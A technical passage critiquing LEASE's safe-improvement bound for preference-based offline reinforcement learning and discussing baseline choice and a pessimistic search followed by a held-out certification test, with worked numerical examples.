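*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) claims a safe improvement guarantee for preference data. Its algorithm starts with a small set of labelled pairs. It generates more pairs with a learned transition model, labels them with its own reward model, and keeps those on which an ensemble of reward models is confident and agrees. An existing offline method then learns the policy from the fitted reward.

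The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\mu)-J(\hat\pi)\le\xi+\frac{1+C_R(\hat\pi)}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{4C\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{NL^2}}+\sqrt{\frac{4R_{\max}^2\log(1/\delta)}{NL}}\right).$$

Here N is the number of comparisons, L the length of each compared segment, R_max a bound on the reward per step, 𝒩 the size of the reward class and C an unknown constant. C_R(π̂) divides the average error of the fitted reward on the learned policy's behaviour by its average error on the data. This ratio can't be computed, because it contains the true reward. It also depends on the learned policy rather than on a well-covered target, so the bound lacks the main benefit of pessimism. The ratio can be infinite merely because the fitted reward's errors on the data cancel. If the fitted reward is 1 too high on half of the recorded steps and 1 too low on the rest, the denominator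 is 0.

The remaining term, ξ, bounds how much worse the learned policy may be than μ under the fitted reward. It comes from the offline method and doesn't shrink with more labels. For CQL, one of the two methods that LEASE uses, ξ is a sampling error minus a gain from cautious training, so it can be negative.

The theorem guarantees improvement only when the whole right-hand side is zero or less. Otherwise, it only limits how much worse than μ the policy can be. The second term is always positive, so the policy has to outperform μ under the fitted reward by more than the allowance for errors in that reward. With 100 comparisons of 50-step segments, R_max = 1, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and C_R = 1, the last square root alone contributes about 10, on a scale where total reward can't exceed 100. ξ would then have to be below about −10 even if the term with C were zero.

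The proof also has a gap. It relies on accurate choice probabilities implying that the fitted reward is accurate on average, but adding 1 to every reward leaves all choice probabilities unchanged and makes the average error 1. The same step uses ¼ as the smallest slope of the logistic curve, although ¼ is the largest. A repair would bound the error in the difference between the two policies' rewards, where any added constant cancels, and would replace the factor 4 with the much larger κ. The theorem also describes a reward model trained only on labelled pairs, without the generated pairs that distinguish LEASE.

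In experiments with 100 labels, generated pairs raised the average CQL score over six movement tasks from 59.4 to 64.4, close to the 64.5 that CQL reached with 2,000 labels. With IQL, the other offline method, they raised the average only from 65.2 to 66.4, while 2,000 labels gave 77.9. These scores alone don't show improvement over μ, but Cheng and colleagues list the data-collecting policies' scores for datasets with the same names. If the versions match, LEASE scored below the data-collecting policy on 5 of 12 datasets with either offline method. On one hand-manipulation task, the better of its two scores was 5.7, while the human demonstrations it learned from scored 28.6.

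### Which baseline?

A weak baseline makes the improvement guarantee easy to satisfy. Suppose the model in use gives b 90% of the time and a otherwise, for a performance of 0.36, but the user chooses as the baseline an older model that always gives a, for a performance of 0. A new policy that gives b only 30% of the time has performance 0.12, so it satisfies the guarantee but is worse than the model in use. If the baseline produced random words, almost any fluent model would satisfy the guarantee.

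A strong baseline leaves little room for improvement, and small improvements take many comparisons to certify. Detecting an improvement of 0.04 takes about 100 times as many comparisons as detecting one of 0.4.

It also matters whether the data contain the baseline's behaviour. Suppose the baseline always gives c, the worst of the three responses, and c loses three of its four comparisons with a, as one would expect. With the slack of 12.2 from the grid example, the confidence set still contains rewards that put c as much as 4.8 above a. The worst-case lead over the baseline is then −4.8 for a and −4.4 for b, so the algorithm keeps c, although b is better by 1.4. The crude slack explains only part of this failure. Exact 95% bounds still allow c to be 1.11 above a, while guaranteeing only that b is at least 0.29 above a. The suboptimality bound is also weaker, because its coverage coefficient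 now includes errors about c. For the target that always gives b, the coefficient rises from 1.00 to 15.9.

The policy in use is the natural baseline, and certification is easiest if that policy also collected the data. If an older policy collected the data, a user may want protection against doing worse than either policy. The algorithm can then require the new policy to have a worst-case lead of at least 0 over each of them. There may be no policy that meets both requirements, even among the two baselines, so the algorithm must be able to return "no solution found".

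### A cautious search followed by a test

The argument linking the two guarantees requires an exact solution of the max-min problem, which is infeasible for neural networks. But the proof uses only the facts that the true reward is in the confidence set and that the returned policy's worst-case lead over the baseline is at least 0. A user can therefore find a candidate by any method, using all the data, and then check that its worst-case lead is at least 0. The confidence set is valid for all policies at once, so the failure probability stays at δ however many candidates the user checks. Each check is a single minimisation instead of a nested search, though it still has to find the true minimum.

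A test on held-out data, as in High Confidence Policy Improvement, needs fewer comparisons than a confidence set because it has to be valid for only one candidate. In the three-response example, a typical dataset needs about 620 comparisons of a with b before the confidence set rules out a lead of zero. With 80 held-out comparisons, a test that simply counts wins certifies b about half of the time. However, the test requires splitting the dataset, and its threshold must be stricter for each additional candidate.

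The search should still be pessimistic, because the test can only reject a bad candidate, not supply a better one. In the earlier case, there are fifty responses like c, each with four comparisons against a, and 1,000 comparisons of a with b. Half of the data go to the search and half to the test. In about 98% of datasets, some response like c wins both of its comparisons in the first half, and plain maximisation picks it. Its two held-out comparisons are too few for it to pass the test, so the result is "no solution found". A search that ranks responses by their individual 95% lower bounds instead picks b, which passes the test if it wins at least 269 of its 500 held-out comparisons. This search and the test together return b in more than 99% of datasets.

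The search can be less strict here than if it alone provided the guarantee. With bounds corrected for all 51 responses, the search would return a in about one dataset in ten. The user can also tune the penalty on the first half of the data without affecting the test.

The combined procedure has both guarantees if the search has a valid suboptimality bound. Suppose the candidate is within ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ₁, and the test accepts a candidate worse than the baseline with probability at most δ₂. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, any new policy the procedure returns is both within ε of the target and no worse than the baseline. If the target's lead over the baseline exceeds ε by enough for the test to detect, the procedure will usually return a new policy. Otherwise it may keep the baseline, which can be much worse than the target.

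HC-RLHF and POSTPI both have this two-step form. Counting wins was enough in the example because it had only one prompt. With many prompts, a test of mean reward needs a reward model or a confidence set, so the test also depends on assumptions about realizability and the link function.
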